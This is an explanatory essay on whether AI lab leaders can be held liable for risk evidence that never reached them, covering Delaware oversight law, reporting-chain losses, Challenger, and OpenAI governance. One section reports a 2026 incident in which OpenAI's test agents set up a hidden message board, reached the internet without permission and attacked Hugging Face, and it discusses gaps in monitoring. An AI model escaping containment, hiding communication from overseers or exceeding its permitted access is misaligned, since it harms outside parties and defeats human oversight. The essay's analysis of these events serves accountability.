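# Holding AI lab leaders liable for risk information that never reached them

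## What kinds of liability could reach leaders who were not told of a risk?

AI labs, the companies that train large AI models and sell access to them, test each model before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping a user make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. The people who decide on the release seldom run these tests or read the raw results. They work from reports that staff at each level of the company shorten before passing them up. Test results, incident reports and staff warnings about the harm a model could do (risk evidence) can therefore reach them in weakened form or not at all. If the model later does harm, the lab's leaders, meaning its directors and senior officers, may be able to say truthfully that nobody told them of the risk.

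In US law, whether leaders are liable for a risk they were not told about depends in large part on who brings the case and what that person must prove about the leaders' state of mind. About two thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated in Delaware, according to a 2026 overview by the corporate lawyer Meson. Under that state's company law, leaders who failed to oversee a risk are liable only if they acted in bad faith, meaning they knew they were failing in their duty. But a court can convict an executive under food and drug law even if the executive knew nothing of the violation.

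### Who sits where in a lab

A company's directors make up its board, the small group at the top whom shareholders usually elect. Under Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board either manages the company's business or directs the people who manage it. In a large company, it directs them. An essay on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance explains that older statutes, read literally, required directors to run daily business, which nobody intended for a large company. In 1974 an American Bar Association committee added wording to its model statute that let boards direct the business instead. Directors settle long-term plans and hire and fire the executives, according to *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's guide for the public.

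Officers run the company from day to day. The chief executive, the chief financial officer and the general counsel (the top lawyer) are officers, and a board resolution or the bylaws set out their duties. One person can be both an officer and a director, and chief executives often sit on the boards that can dismiss them.

The managers of safety work rank below the officers, and the people who run the tests rank below those managers. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house experts assess a model's risks and draft a report, and colleagues comment on it. The chief executive and the "Responsible Scaling Officer", who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the release can go ahead. They send the report, the comments and their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps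 to choose the directors, only after they have decided. The board and the trust must approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

OpenAI has a similar chain of reporting. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, test results go into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, whose members are appointed by the company's leadership. The group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides, with or without the group's involvement. A board committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. But OpenAI announced that company leadership would brief this committee on the safety tests of major releases, so unless the committee asks for more, it hears about the tests from the executives whose decisions it oversees. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May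 2026 lists other senior posts involved in this work, including a head of safety systems, a head of preparedness and a chief compliance officer.

These arrangements change quickly. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, after AI agents in one of its own tests had escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Financial Times wrote that OpenAI had also disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI denied this and said that its research leads for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to one head of safety.

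### An invented example

Suppose that a test team asks a new model 40 times for help with something dangerous, and the model helps 12 times, or 30% of the time. The lab's limit is 20%. The team lead writes to the vice president for safety that the rate is "elevated in some settings". The vice president writes "acceptable after mitigations", meaning that the lab has since added protections. The directors see a slide with a green mark beside the model. The lab releases the model, somebody uses it for the same dangerous task, and people get hurt.

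The limit has a real counterpart in the "indicative thresholds" of OpenAI's framework, which are scores that the company fixes in advance as signs that a model may have reached a dangerous capability. Crossing one is not conclusive, because the Safety Advisory Group also weighs how sound the test was. A manager could reasonably question the test here too, because a model whose true failure rate was exactly 20% would still fail 12 or more times in 40 in about one of every eleven runs. That makes it harder to tell afterwards whether someone who softened the finding did so in good faith.

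### Who can sue or prosecute, and who pays

People who are harmed can sue in tort, the branch of law that lets victims of civil wrongs claim damages, but they will nearly always sue the company. An employer is liable for what its employees do in the course of their work, and it has far more money than any of them. Directors and officers are generally personally liable only for torts they took part in, and a leader who never heard of the test result will seldom have taken part in one. Stricter tort rules would not change this much. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) discusses Gabriel Weil's proposal that AI developers should pay for the harm they cause however careful they were, but the company would still be the one paying. Victims also do not always sue. Hugging Face, for example, formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage, which Slabe thinks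 was rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry.

Tort can still cost leaders money indirectly. If the lab has to pay victims, it may have a claim against the leaders who let the loss happen, though the victims would get nothing from that claim. Directors and officers are fiduciaries, which means they must put the interests of the company and its shareholders first. They are personally liable if they breach their duties, as the law firm Mintz (2022) explains.

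Corporate leaders have two main duties, care and loyalty. The duty of care requires them to make decisions on adequate information. Directors need not read everything, but according to the State of Delaware's guide, they should critically review what managers give them. Courts intervene only for gross negligence, which is a drastic departure from what a careful person in that position would do. Even then, a company's charter can exempt its directors from paying damages. The Delaware Code also protects directors who rely in good faith on officers' reports, though the provision names only directors as protected. The duty of loyalty requires good faith, and no charter can waive damages for breaching it. Delaware courts include in it the duty of oversight, which is to try in good faith to set up a reporting system and to heed what it shows.

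Officers have less protection than directors. Since 2022, a company's charter has been able to free certain senior officers from some damages for carelessness, but not when the claim comes from the company or from shareholders on its behalf, as the law firm Jones Day (2022) points out. A release like the one in the example would lead to that sort of claim. A grossly negligent chief executive could therefore owe damages even if an equally negligent director owed none.

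A company rarely sues its own leaders, since they control it. In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues in the company's name, usually because the company has a claim against a director or officer and will not pursue it. If the suit succeeds, the money goes to the company, not the shareholder, according to USLegal's *Shareholder Derivative Suit Law and Legal Definition*. The defendants normally file a motion to dismiss, asking the judge to end the case at the outset because the complaint, even if true, describes no breach of the law. If the motion fails, the claim can go forward, but the court has not yet found anyone liable. Many of the well-known Delaware rulings on oversight decide only this motion, including a 2019 ruling on an ice cream maker whose products caused a fatal listeria outbreak.

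The state can also bring cases. Prosecutors can seek fines and prison, and regulators can seek penalties or orders. Slabe argues for using criminal law on the grounds that damages only move money between two parties, while a conviction condemns what happened and can come with orders to withdraw a model or build a compliance programme under supervision. But Slabe also argues that no offence a prosecutor could charge squarely fits what happened to Hugging Face, because an AI system is not a legal person, although a person who did what the agents did would have committed several crimes. If a company has committed an offence under food and drug law, prosecutors can use the responsible corporate officer doctrine against an officer who had the power to prevent or correct it, even if that officer did not know about it.

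When leaders lose a case, their company or its insurer may pay. The Delaware Code allows a company to reimburse directors and officers who acted in good faith. If an outsider or the state brought the case, the company can cover legal fees, settlements, judgments and fines, though in a criminal case only for someone who had no reasonable cause to think the conduct unlawful. In a derivative suit, it can cover only legal expenses, and it needs the court's permission to do so if the leader is held liable. The company may also buy insurance against liabilities that it could not reimburse itself. Neither reimbursement nor insurance can spare an officer a prison sentence, which is one reason executives fear prosecution more than a much larger civil claim.

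### What was in the leader's mind

Lawyers rank states of mind by how blameworthy they are. In US criminal law, the usual starting point is the *Model Penal Code*, a template for state legislatures (the UMKC School of Law has a copy online). With a narrow exception, people are guilty under the code only if they acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that these terms run from most to least culpable. The drafters hoped the terms would replace words like "maliciously", which had no fixed meaning.

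Purpose is rarely at issue for a leader who was not told of a risk, since almost nobody releases a model in order to hurt people. The more important states of mind are wilful blindness, which courts treat as a form of knowledge, and the complete absence of fault. The examples below all concern the chief executive of the invented lab.

| State of mind | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | The leader knows the fact. | She opens the team's spreadsheet, sees 12 failures in 40 and approves the release. |
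| Wilful blindness | The leader suspects the fact and takes steps to avoid confirming it. | She hears that a bad result is waiting and tells staff to send it after the launch. |
| Recklessness | The leader sees a serious risk and goes ahead regardless. | She knows that the team ran out of time to check the new protections, and releases the model anyway. |
| Negligence | The leader misses a risk that a careful person would have noticed. | She reads "acceptable after mitigations" and never asks what needed mitigating. |
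| No fault | The leader took all reasonable care. | She asks for the raw data and hires an outside checker, and the vice president forges the figures for both. |

Delaware's terms do not match these exactly. Gross negligence is close to recklessness. Bad faith is closer to knowledge, but it requires the leader to have known something different. A director who never heard of the 12 failures can still act in bad faith if she knew that the board had no means of hearing about such things and chose to leave it that way. Strict liability, at the other end of the range, does not depend on fault. The responsible corporate officer doctrine comes close to strict liability, although, as Slabe notes, an officer can avoid liability by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

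### Four ways of not knowing

There are four possible reasons the hypothetical lab's directors did not know about the 12 failures. The two phrases and the green mark are the same in each case, so a shareholder or prosecutor with no other evidence could not tell which reason applied.

In one possible case, *no channel*, nobody ever set up a way for the test team to report to the board. The lab has no safety committee and no regular safety report, and the vice president's sentence is in a launch file that no director has reason to open. The green mark comes from the product team, who use it to show that the launch is on schedule.

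Risk information can also be lost when a lab has a route for reporting it to leaders and everyone along that route writes what they believe. This is *honest loss*. For example, a team lead sees that nine of the twelve failures in a test came from one style of prompt, and so describes the risk as "elevated in some settings". The vice president knows that engineers have added a filter against that style, wrongly assumes that somebody repeated the test with the filter on, and calls the risk "acceptable". An assistant preparing the slides has three colours to choose from and marks the risk green. None of these people lied, though some may have been careless.

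In *concealment*, the vice president types the same sentence with the spreadsheet open. She knows the rate, the limit, and that nobody has tested the filter. She expects the directors to delay the launch if they see the figures, so she leaves them out and tells the team lead not to circulate them. She has actual knowledge, but the people above her do not, even if the board had asked for exactly this report.

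*Avoidance* begins months earlier. After an awkward board meeting about a previous model, the chief executive tells the vice president that he wants no raw test numbers in writing and only conclusions in board papers. The vice president's sentence is what he asked for. When the team lead offers to take him through the results before the launch, he says there is no need. If the directors know nothing of his instruction, they are victims of concealment by the chief executive.

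## How is evidence of a model's risks lost or changed on its way up?

Evidence of risk can be lost at any step between a test and the board, and most of these losses can happen without anyone lying. A lab may never run the test, or may fail to notice an incident. Once it has a result, staff may shorten it, soften it, keep it to themselves, pass it to lawyers or reinterpret the limit that the model exceeded. In the best-documented case at an AI lab, the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, staff had seen warning signs about seven weeks before the company understood what was happening. OpenAI attributes the delay partly to weak escalation, and nothing in its account suggests that anyone hid the signs from its leaders.

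AI risk researchers have studied reporting less than testing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews the unsolved problems in how labs identify, analyse and reduce risks, but leaves out recording, reporting and communication to keep the scope manageable. Much of the evidence on reporting therefore comes from older industries and from experiments in other settings.

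### Following one result upwards

In the invented lab, a model helped with a dangerous task in 12 of 40 trials, or 30%, against a limit of 20%. The first possible failure is that the lab never ran those trials. Safety teams work to launch dates, and a team short of time has to choose which tests to drop. In 2024 an unnamed OpenAI representative acknowledged that the company had squeezed its safety review of GPT-4o into a single week, according to techyes' *Openai safety concerns agi*, a copy of an article from The Verge. A company spokesperson said the launch "didn't cut corners". If a report to the board lists only completed tests, the directors cannot tell which ones are missing.

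An incident can be reported only if someone notices it. OpenAI monitors the written reasoning of many of its models for signs of misbehaviour, but it had not turned this monitoring on for the tests from which its agents escaped. OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

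If the lab does run the test, the uncertainty is usually the next thing lost. Twelve failures in 40 trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 18% to 45%. The team lead's phrase, "elevated in some settings", drops both the 30% figure and the range. Replacing a number with a phrase can change a decision even if the reader guesses the number correctly. *Words or Numbers* (2025) reports an experiment in which some participants saw a likelihood as a number and others saw it as a phrase, such as "likely" or "about as likely as not". Each then chose a reservation price, the price at which they would just accept a deal. At medium and high likelihoods, those who saw phrases chose lower prices. Two of the estimated gaps were about 14 and 23, where prices ranged from near 0 to near 200. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted the comparison to cover people who had understood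 the phrase as intended. A vice president who correctly takes "elevated" to mean 30% might therefore still act differently from one who has read "30%".

AI models can also write a lab's summaries, but these lose much the same details. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) describes a chain in which AI models passed on a text 100 times. The main places, organisations and central figures survived, but hedges, quotations and qualifications disappeared quickly. About 30% of vote counts and 35% of dates remained at the end. When the researchers then asked the model to present the text to a human reader, the average number of surviving details barely changed, from 8.7 to 8.8. Names, dates and vote counts had half-lives of 7 to 57 steps, so most would survive a lab's chain of perhaps four steps. Hedges are lost more easily, and readers of a safety report often need them to see that a result is in doubt.

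People also hold back news because it is bad. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser called this the "mum effect" in 1970, after finding that people asked to pass on a message were less willing to volunteer its contents if the news was bad. In 2003 Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin published interviews with 40 employees, 85% of whom said that at least once they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The sample was small, and the study does not show how often employees withhold any particular warning. But it suggests that a team lead might say "elevated in some settings" instead of "over the limit" simply because she expects the vice president to dislike the second phrase.

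Some findings go only to lawyers, because US law generally keeps confidential what a client tells a lawyer to get legal advice, and a manager may therefore ask staff to send a worrying result to the legal department and nobody else. This can be reasonable, since people may analyse a failure more frankly if an opponent in court will not read the analysis. Telling a lawyer about a test result does not make the result itself secret, but fewer people inside the company see it, and the lawyers may not pass it on. In 2014 General Motors asked the former prosecutor Anton Valukas to investigate why it had taken more than ten years to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch. He found that outside lawyers had warned GM's in-house lawyers that a jury might award punitive damages over the crashes, and that the in-house lawyers did not take the problem to the general counsel.

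Finally, someone may change what the limit means. The vice president could decide that the 20% limit applies to the model with its new filter on, so a 30% failure rate without the filter breaks no rule. The filtered model might meet the limit, but only a second test could show that. Either way, the directors see a green mark and no sign that the limit now applies to the filtered model.

### Why a fairly reliable chain loses most warnings

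Suppose the result has to pass through the tester, the team lead, the vice president and the assistant who prepares the slides, and each has an 80% chance of passing a warning on intact. The chance that the warning arrives intact is then 80% for the team lead, 64% for the vice president, 51% for the assistant and about 41% for the directors. For 90% of warnings to reach the directors intact, each person would have to pass on about 97.4% of them intact.

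The calculation assumes that each person's chance of passing on a warning is the same whatever happened to earlier warnings or at earlier steps. That assumption is wrong whenever the same pressure affects all four people. Suppose that half of all warnings come up at quiet times, when each person passes on 95%, and half come up just before a launch, when each person passes on 65%. The average is still 80%, but the directors now hear roughly half of all warnings instead of 41%. They hear 81% of the quiet-time warnings but only 18% of those raised just before a launch, when a warning is most likely to affect the decision.

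Independence can also fail because people react to each other. A vice president who knows that her team lead tends to understate risks may ask for the spreadsheet and recover the lost information. But the loss may go uncorrected if each person assumes that someone lower down has already checked.

A low figure is not always bad, because a large lab produces far more results than a board could read, and managers are supposed to filter out false alarms. The 0.8 should be read as covering only warnings the directors would have wanted to hear.

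### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. An O-ring, a rubber seal in a booster rocket joint, had failed. President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state. In its report that June, the commission traced what had happened to the warnings about the seals.

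NASA reviewed each launch at four levels. Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, was at Level IV, the lowest. Managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, who supervised the boosters, were at Level III. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme from Houston, was at Level II. Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA's headquarters, was at Level I and made the final decision.

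On the evening before the launch, with a very cold night forecast, Thiokol's engineers warned Marshall in a teleconference that cold O-rings might not seal. The company recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the coldest temperature at which the joints had flown. Marshall's managers criticized the reasoning. Thiokol asked to talk in private, and a senior vice president there told the head of engineering to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Four managers then reversed the recommendation, although their engineers still objected. In their statement to Marshall, the managers called the temperature data "not conclusive".

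The warning stopped at Level III. Two Marshall managers, Lawrence Mulloy and Stanley Reinartz, had heard the original recommendation and the argument over it. They spoke to Aldrich later that night about the weather and the booster recovery ships, but did not mention the O-rings. Reinartz told the commission that he considered the matter resolved because Thiokol had agreed to the launch. Moore and Aldrich approved the launch without knowing that the contractor had first advised against it or that its engineers still opposed it. The commission thought it "highly unlikely" that they would have gone ahead if they had known all the facts.

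Earlier warnings had stopped at the same place. After damage to the seals in 1985, Marshall put a formal constraint on launches, so the shuttle could not fly until someone solved the problem or waived the constraint. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. Neither Moore nor Aldrich knew about the constraint or the waivers.

Some of the evidence was unclear before anyone passed it up. People at Thiokol and Marshall had looked for a link between cold and seal damage by comparing only the flights with damaged seals, which showed no obvious pattern. The commission included the undamaged flights too, and found that seals were damaged on every flight below 66°F but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer. The engineers were right about the cold, but they could have used their own records to make a stronger argument in the teleconference.

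It is still unclear which of the four cases this was. The commission criticised Marshall for trying to contain serious problems instead of reporting them upwards, which comes close to concealment. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the shuttle had returned safely with damaged seals so often that engineers and managers had come to see the damage as normal, and that the managers followed the rules as they understood them. If she is right, this was honest loss. The calls and documents fit both readings, so the answer depends on what Mulloy and Reinartz believed that night.

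### When a company manages the evidence

Thiokol's managers had a customer to please, and companies often have financial reasons to prefer that a risk stay unproven. Ezell and Bucknall's *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* looks at how companies with such incentives have handled evidence in the tobacco, drug and chemical industries. It sorts their practices into four types: generation, visibility, credibility and acknowledgment. These cover what a company tells regulators and the public as well as what its own staff and leaders get to see.

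*Generation* is about which research a company does and how. In the early 1980s Victor DeNoble, a psychologist at the cigarette maker Philip Morris, found that rats would press a lever to get nicotine, which suggested that nicotine was addictive. The company made him withdraw a paper on the work and closed his laboratory in 1984. Later executives could not learn the results of other experiments he might have run there, because those experiments were never done.

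*Visibility* is about who sees the results. In 1981 the chemical company DuPont learned that C8, a chemical used to make Teflon, had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus. DuPont did not tell the US Environmental Protection Agency. In 2005 it agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects, without admitting liability. *INDRA* (2026) presents an AI tool for searching industry archives and uses it to build a timeline of chemical manufacturers' efforts to suppress evidence that the weedkiller paraquat causes Parkinson's disease.

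The third type, *credibility*, concerns how people interpret evidence and whether they trust it. In a trial that the drug company Merck published in 2000, arthritis patients taking its painkiller Vioxx had about four times as many heart attacks as patients taking an older drug, naproxen. Merck said this was because naproxen protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not rule this out. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after a trial against a placebo showed that Vioxx itself raised the risk. The vice president's "acceptable after mitigations" similarly offers a plausible but untested reason to discount a bad figure.

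*Acknowledgment* is about whether a company admits a risk, even to itself. In 1994 the heads of seven US tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. *INDRA* describes the "College of Tobacco Knowledge", where the Tobacco Institute, an industry lobby group, trained companies' employees and allies to speak favourably about cigarettes in public. In the invented lab, the chief executive's instruction to keep raw test numbers out of writing is a problem of acknowledgment.

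These types describe what happens to the evidence, not why, so each can include honest conduct. A lab may drop a test because it is badly designed, and Merck's scientists may have believed their explanation. The types are useful for finding where evidence went missing, but a court would still have to ask what people knew. They also overlap. In DeNoble's case, closing his laboratory stopped new research and withdrawing his paper hid research he had already done.

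*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws a lesson for AI from the tobacco cases, since the labs know the most about their own models' abilities and risks. Lawsuits eventually exposed the tobacco companies' internal research, but only after enormous harm to public health. Technology companies also appear to have tried to influence how their researchers present findings. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), which compares large technology companies with the tobacco industry, cites a Reuters report that Google had told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in AI research.

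### What OpenAI's directors heard before November 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". He returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. One of them, Helen Toner, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information several times about the company's few formal safety processes.

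For example, the journalist Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that Altman told the directors an internal safety board had approved three new features of GPT-4. Toner reportedly asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one.

These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes what they imply. Bret Taylor, who became the board's chair after the dismissal, responded to Toner by citing a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The review concluded that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety. OpenAI published only a summary of it.

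In October 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former director who had also voted for the dismissal, testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He said he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Much of its evidence had come from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and he had not checked some of the claims with the people involved. His testimony is good evidence of what he believed and sent, but weaker evidence that the claims were true, since many had reached him second-hand. If Toner's account is accurate, the chief executive concealed information from the directors, and careful reporting by his staff would not have been enough if it all went through him.

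### The escape of July 2026

The evidence about how OpenAI missed the signs that its agents were escaping is much better, because the company published a detailed account. While OpenAI was training and testing new models, agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave each other messages in Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software. They also used Artifactory to reach the internet. The table combines OpenAI's timeline with details from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

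| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to agents using the board and let the test continue. |
| 5 July | After an outage, the security team opens an incident. It later rebuilds Artifactory, which happens to wipe the board. |
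| 8 July | Agents set up a new board after the tests have resumed. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack. OpenAI contacts it, unaware that its own agents were responsible. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity, and then to the link with Hugging Face. |

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, filed against OpenAI and four other AI developers, alleges that OpenAI did not discover the incident until days after it happened. A complaint is only one side's case, but OpenAI's own dates support this allegation, since nine days passed between the start of the break-in and the discovery of the link. Hugging Face had called in the FBI by then, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*.

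OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although one team had seen it in May and another in June. Those leaders may not have been senior officers, and OpenAI does not say whether the chief executive or any director had heard about the earlier sightings. On the published facts, this looks most like honest loss, perhaps made worse by the lack of a clear route for information between teams.

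OpenAI's two accounts of its own mistake also differ by a word. The company wrote in its technical report, as quoted by Axios, that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It wrote in the blog post summarising that report that they "should have". The summary is blunter than the original here, although the usual concern is that a summary will be softer.

OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour, but they could examine only part of this history. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, write that three researchers had six days to go through more than a million message board entries. The researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had been involved in the incident. According to Jackson and Ford, they were allowed to examine the period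 from 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. Both periods leave out the first sighting in May, and Fortune's also leaves out the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. This is a limit on visibility in Ezell and Bucknall's sense. It may have an innocent explanation, since Jackson and Ford accept that the task was huge and the time was short.

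After the incident, OpenAI said that its board's Safety and Security Committee would oversee the company's review, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports. By 1 August, the review had found evidence that other agents had also escaped, according to Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI finds evidence other AI agents escaped containment* (2026).

### David Robinson's resignation

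David Robinson left OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that his colleagues were smart and tried to make good choices, but that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care. He wanted labs to work more like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup so that one human mistake could not cause a disaster. He also called OpenAI's culture "broken" in an interview with Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*.

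Robinson knew the reports as an insider, so his view of them deserves weight, but it is one former employee's judgement, and he gave no figures for how often warnings were lost. These criticisms are about speed and care, and none is an accusation that someone hid a result from OpenAI's leaders. They fit the second version of the four-person calculation, in which launch pressure makes everyone in the chain less reliable at once.

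*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. In the same week, the company shelved the launch of a model, Astra, that had failed its safety tests. In that case, at least, a bad result reached people who could stop the release.

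## Are directors liable if they set up no way to hear of a risk?

Directors of a Delaware company can be liable for never setting up a way to hear about a serious risk, but only if they knew they were neglecting their duty. In 1963 the state's highest court held that directors had no duty to look for wrongdoing they had no reason to suspect. Rulings in 1996 and 2006 then required them to make an effort to stay informed. Shareholders have since relied on those rulings to sue directors over contaminated ice cream and two plane crashes. The directors settled in both cases, so no court decided whether they were liable.

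### Price-fixing at Allis-Chalmers

Allis-Chalmers, a maker of electrical equipment, and four of its employees pleaded guilty to conspiring with competitors from 1956 to fix prices and rig bids. Shareholders sued to make the directors repay what this had cost the company. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected their claim in *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers Mfg. Co.* (Wolcott, 1963).

The company had more than 31,000 employees and left pricing to the lowest level of management possible. Its 14 directors reviewed profit goals every year, but not the prices of individual products. They first heard of possible price-fixing in the summer of 1959, from newspaper stories about identical bids to a federal power agency. The shareholders found no evidence that any director had known earlier, so they argued that the board should have had a system for catching such misconduct.

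Wolcott replied that directors could trust their subordinates until something made them suspicious, and did not have to run "a corporate system of espionage". The shareholders pointed to federal orders from 1937 that had forbidden the company to fix prices. The court did not count these orders as a warning, because only three of the directors knew of them, and those three had concluded that the company had done nothing wrong and that it had accepted the orders to avoid an expensive fight.

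Even in 1963, directors who did not know of a risk could be liable, according to Wolcott, if they had recklessly trusted an obviously untrustworthy employee, neglected their duties "cavalierly" or ignored obvious signs of danger. But directors cannot ignore signs that never reach them, so the ruling gave boards little reason to ask for bad news.

### Caremark and the duty to try

US law forbids companies to pay for the referral of patients whose treatment the government funds. In 1994 a grand jury accused Caremark, a health care company, of paying one doctor more than $1.1 million to favour a growth hormone that it sold. The company pleaded guilty to one count of mail fraud and paid about $250 million in fines and repayments. Shareholders sued the directors, and the two sides agreed to a settlement that required some changes in how the company policed itself but no payment.

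Allen (1996), in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, had to decide whether this settlement was fair. He headed the Court of Chancery, Delaware's trial court for company disputes, and approved the settlement because he thought the shareholders' claims were "extremely weak". Caremark had internal audits, a board committee on ethics and written rules about contracts with doctors, and lawyers had told the directors that the contracts were legal.

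Although he did not need to, Allen also discussed what the law required of directors who, unlike Caremark's, had made no such effort. He read the Allis-Chalmers ruling narrowly, as holding that directors do no wrong merely by assuming that employees are honest when they have no grounds to suspect otherwise. He did not think it allowed a board to have no reporting system at all. He reasoned that directors cannot supervise a company without information, and that the Delaware Supreme Court had recently been taking their role more seriously. Federal sentencing guidelines from 1991 had also raised the fines for corporate crime, with reductions for companies that had a programme to detect it, so a board that ignored the guidelines was risking the company's money.

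Allen concluded that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a reporting system they consider adequate. They could decide how detailed it should be. They would be liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as never trying to set up a system. He admitted that this test made liability hard to establish, but thought it good for shareholders, because capable people would be more willing to join boards.

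He also worried that directors who feared being sued over losses would avoid risky projects. Shareholders can bear such risks because they can spread their money over many companies. The argument is reasonable for investors' losses, but it does not apply to people injured by a product, who cannot spread that risk.

### The two routes to liability

Allen was a trial judge, and his discussion was not needed to decide the case. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted his test ten years later in Stone v. Ritter, a suit against the directors of the bank AmSouth. According to Richards, Layton & Finger's *The AmSouth Litigation* (2006), the bank had paid about $50 million to resolve investigations into breaches of bank secrecy and money-laundering rules.

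Under Stone, shareholders can show either that the directors "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system or controls, or that they had a system but "consciously failed to monitor or oversee its operations", and so kept themselves from learning of problems. Either way, the directors must have known that they were not doing their duty. Cleary Gottlieb's *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Extremely Heavy Burden to Hold Directors Liable* approved of how hard this makes it for shareholders to win. In Stone, AmSouth's employees had broken the rules, but the claim against the bank's directors failed because they had put considerable resources into compliance.

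### Why the duty belongs to loyalty

Allen had treated oversight as part of the duty of care, but Stone moved it to the duty of loyalty. Gold, in *The New Concept of Loyalty in Corporate Law*, explains that loyalty traditionally concerned conflicts of interest, such as a director selling the company her own land. After Stone, directors who act in bad faith can be disloyal even if they have no such conflict and are trying to benefit the company. Gold thinks this fits an everyday meaning of loyalty, being true to someone, because a director who knowingly leaves her job undone is not being true to the company.

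The change of label matters because section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's company law lets a company's charter excuse careless directors from paying damages. In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors of Trans Union had been grossly negligent in approving the company's sale after a two-hour meeting, though nobody had shown that they were dishonest. Insurance for directors was already becoming scarce, and in 1986 the legislature passed section 102(b)(7) to reassure them. The exemption can cover even gross negligence, but not disloyalty, bad faith, intentional misconduct or taking an improper personal benefit.

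Most large companies have such a clause, and it would have defeated most oversight claims if oversight had remained part of the duty of care. Allen noted that a similar claim against the directors of Baxter, Caremark's former parent, failed in 1995 partly for this reason. Putting oversight under the duty of loyalty let shareholders get around these clauses, but it also required them to prove more than carelessness.

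Suppose one director of the invented lab assumes, without checking, that some committee reviews tests for dangerous abilities. Another knows that no committee does, and keeps quiet because asking for one might delay launches. Neither hears about the 12 failures. The charter can excuse the first director from damages because she was careless, but it cannot excuse the second because he acted in bad faith.

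The 2022 change that let charters protect some senior officers makes little difference to oversight cases. It covers only claims that shareholders bring for themselves, such as a claim that they were misled before a merger vote, and oversight claims almost always belong to the company. The lab's vice president for safety would also probably not be senior enough to qualify.

### Listeria at Blue Bell

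Blue Bell Creameries made little besides ice cream at its plants in Texas, Oklahoma and Alabama. In 2015 its products infected eight people with listeria, three of whom died. The company recalled all its products, laid off more than a third of its workforce and ran so short of cash that it had to accept an investment on terms that hurt existing shareholders. One of those shareholders sued the directors and two executives, chief executive Paul Kruse and vice president of operations Greg Bridges. Federal prosecutors later charged Kruse personally.

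A shareholder who wants to sue in a company's name must normally first ask the board to bring the case. The shareholder can skip this step by giving specific facts to show that most of the directors could not decide impartially, for instance because they would probably be liable themselves. The defendants do not have to hand over their evidence at this stage, so shareholders rely on a separate right to inspect the company's records, which at Blue Bell included board minutes.

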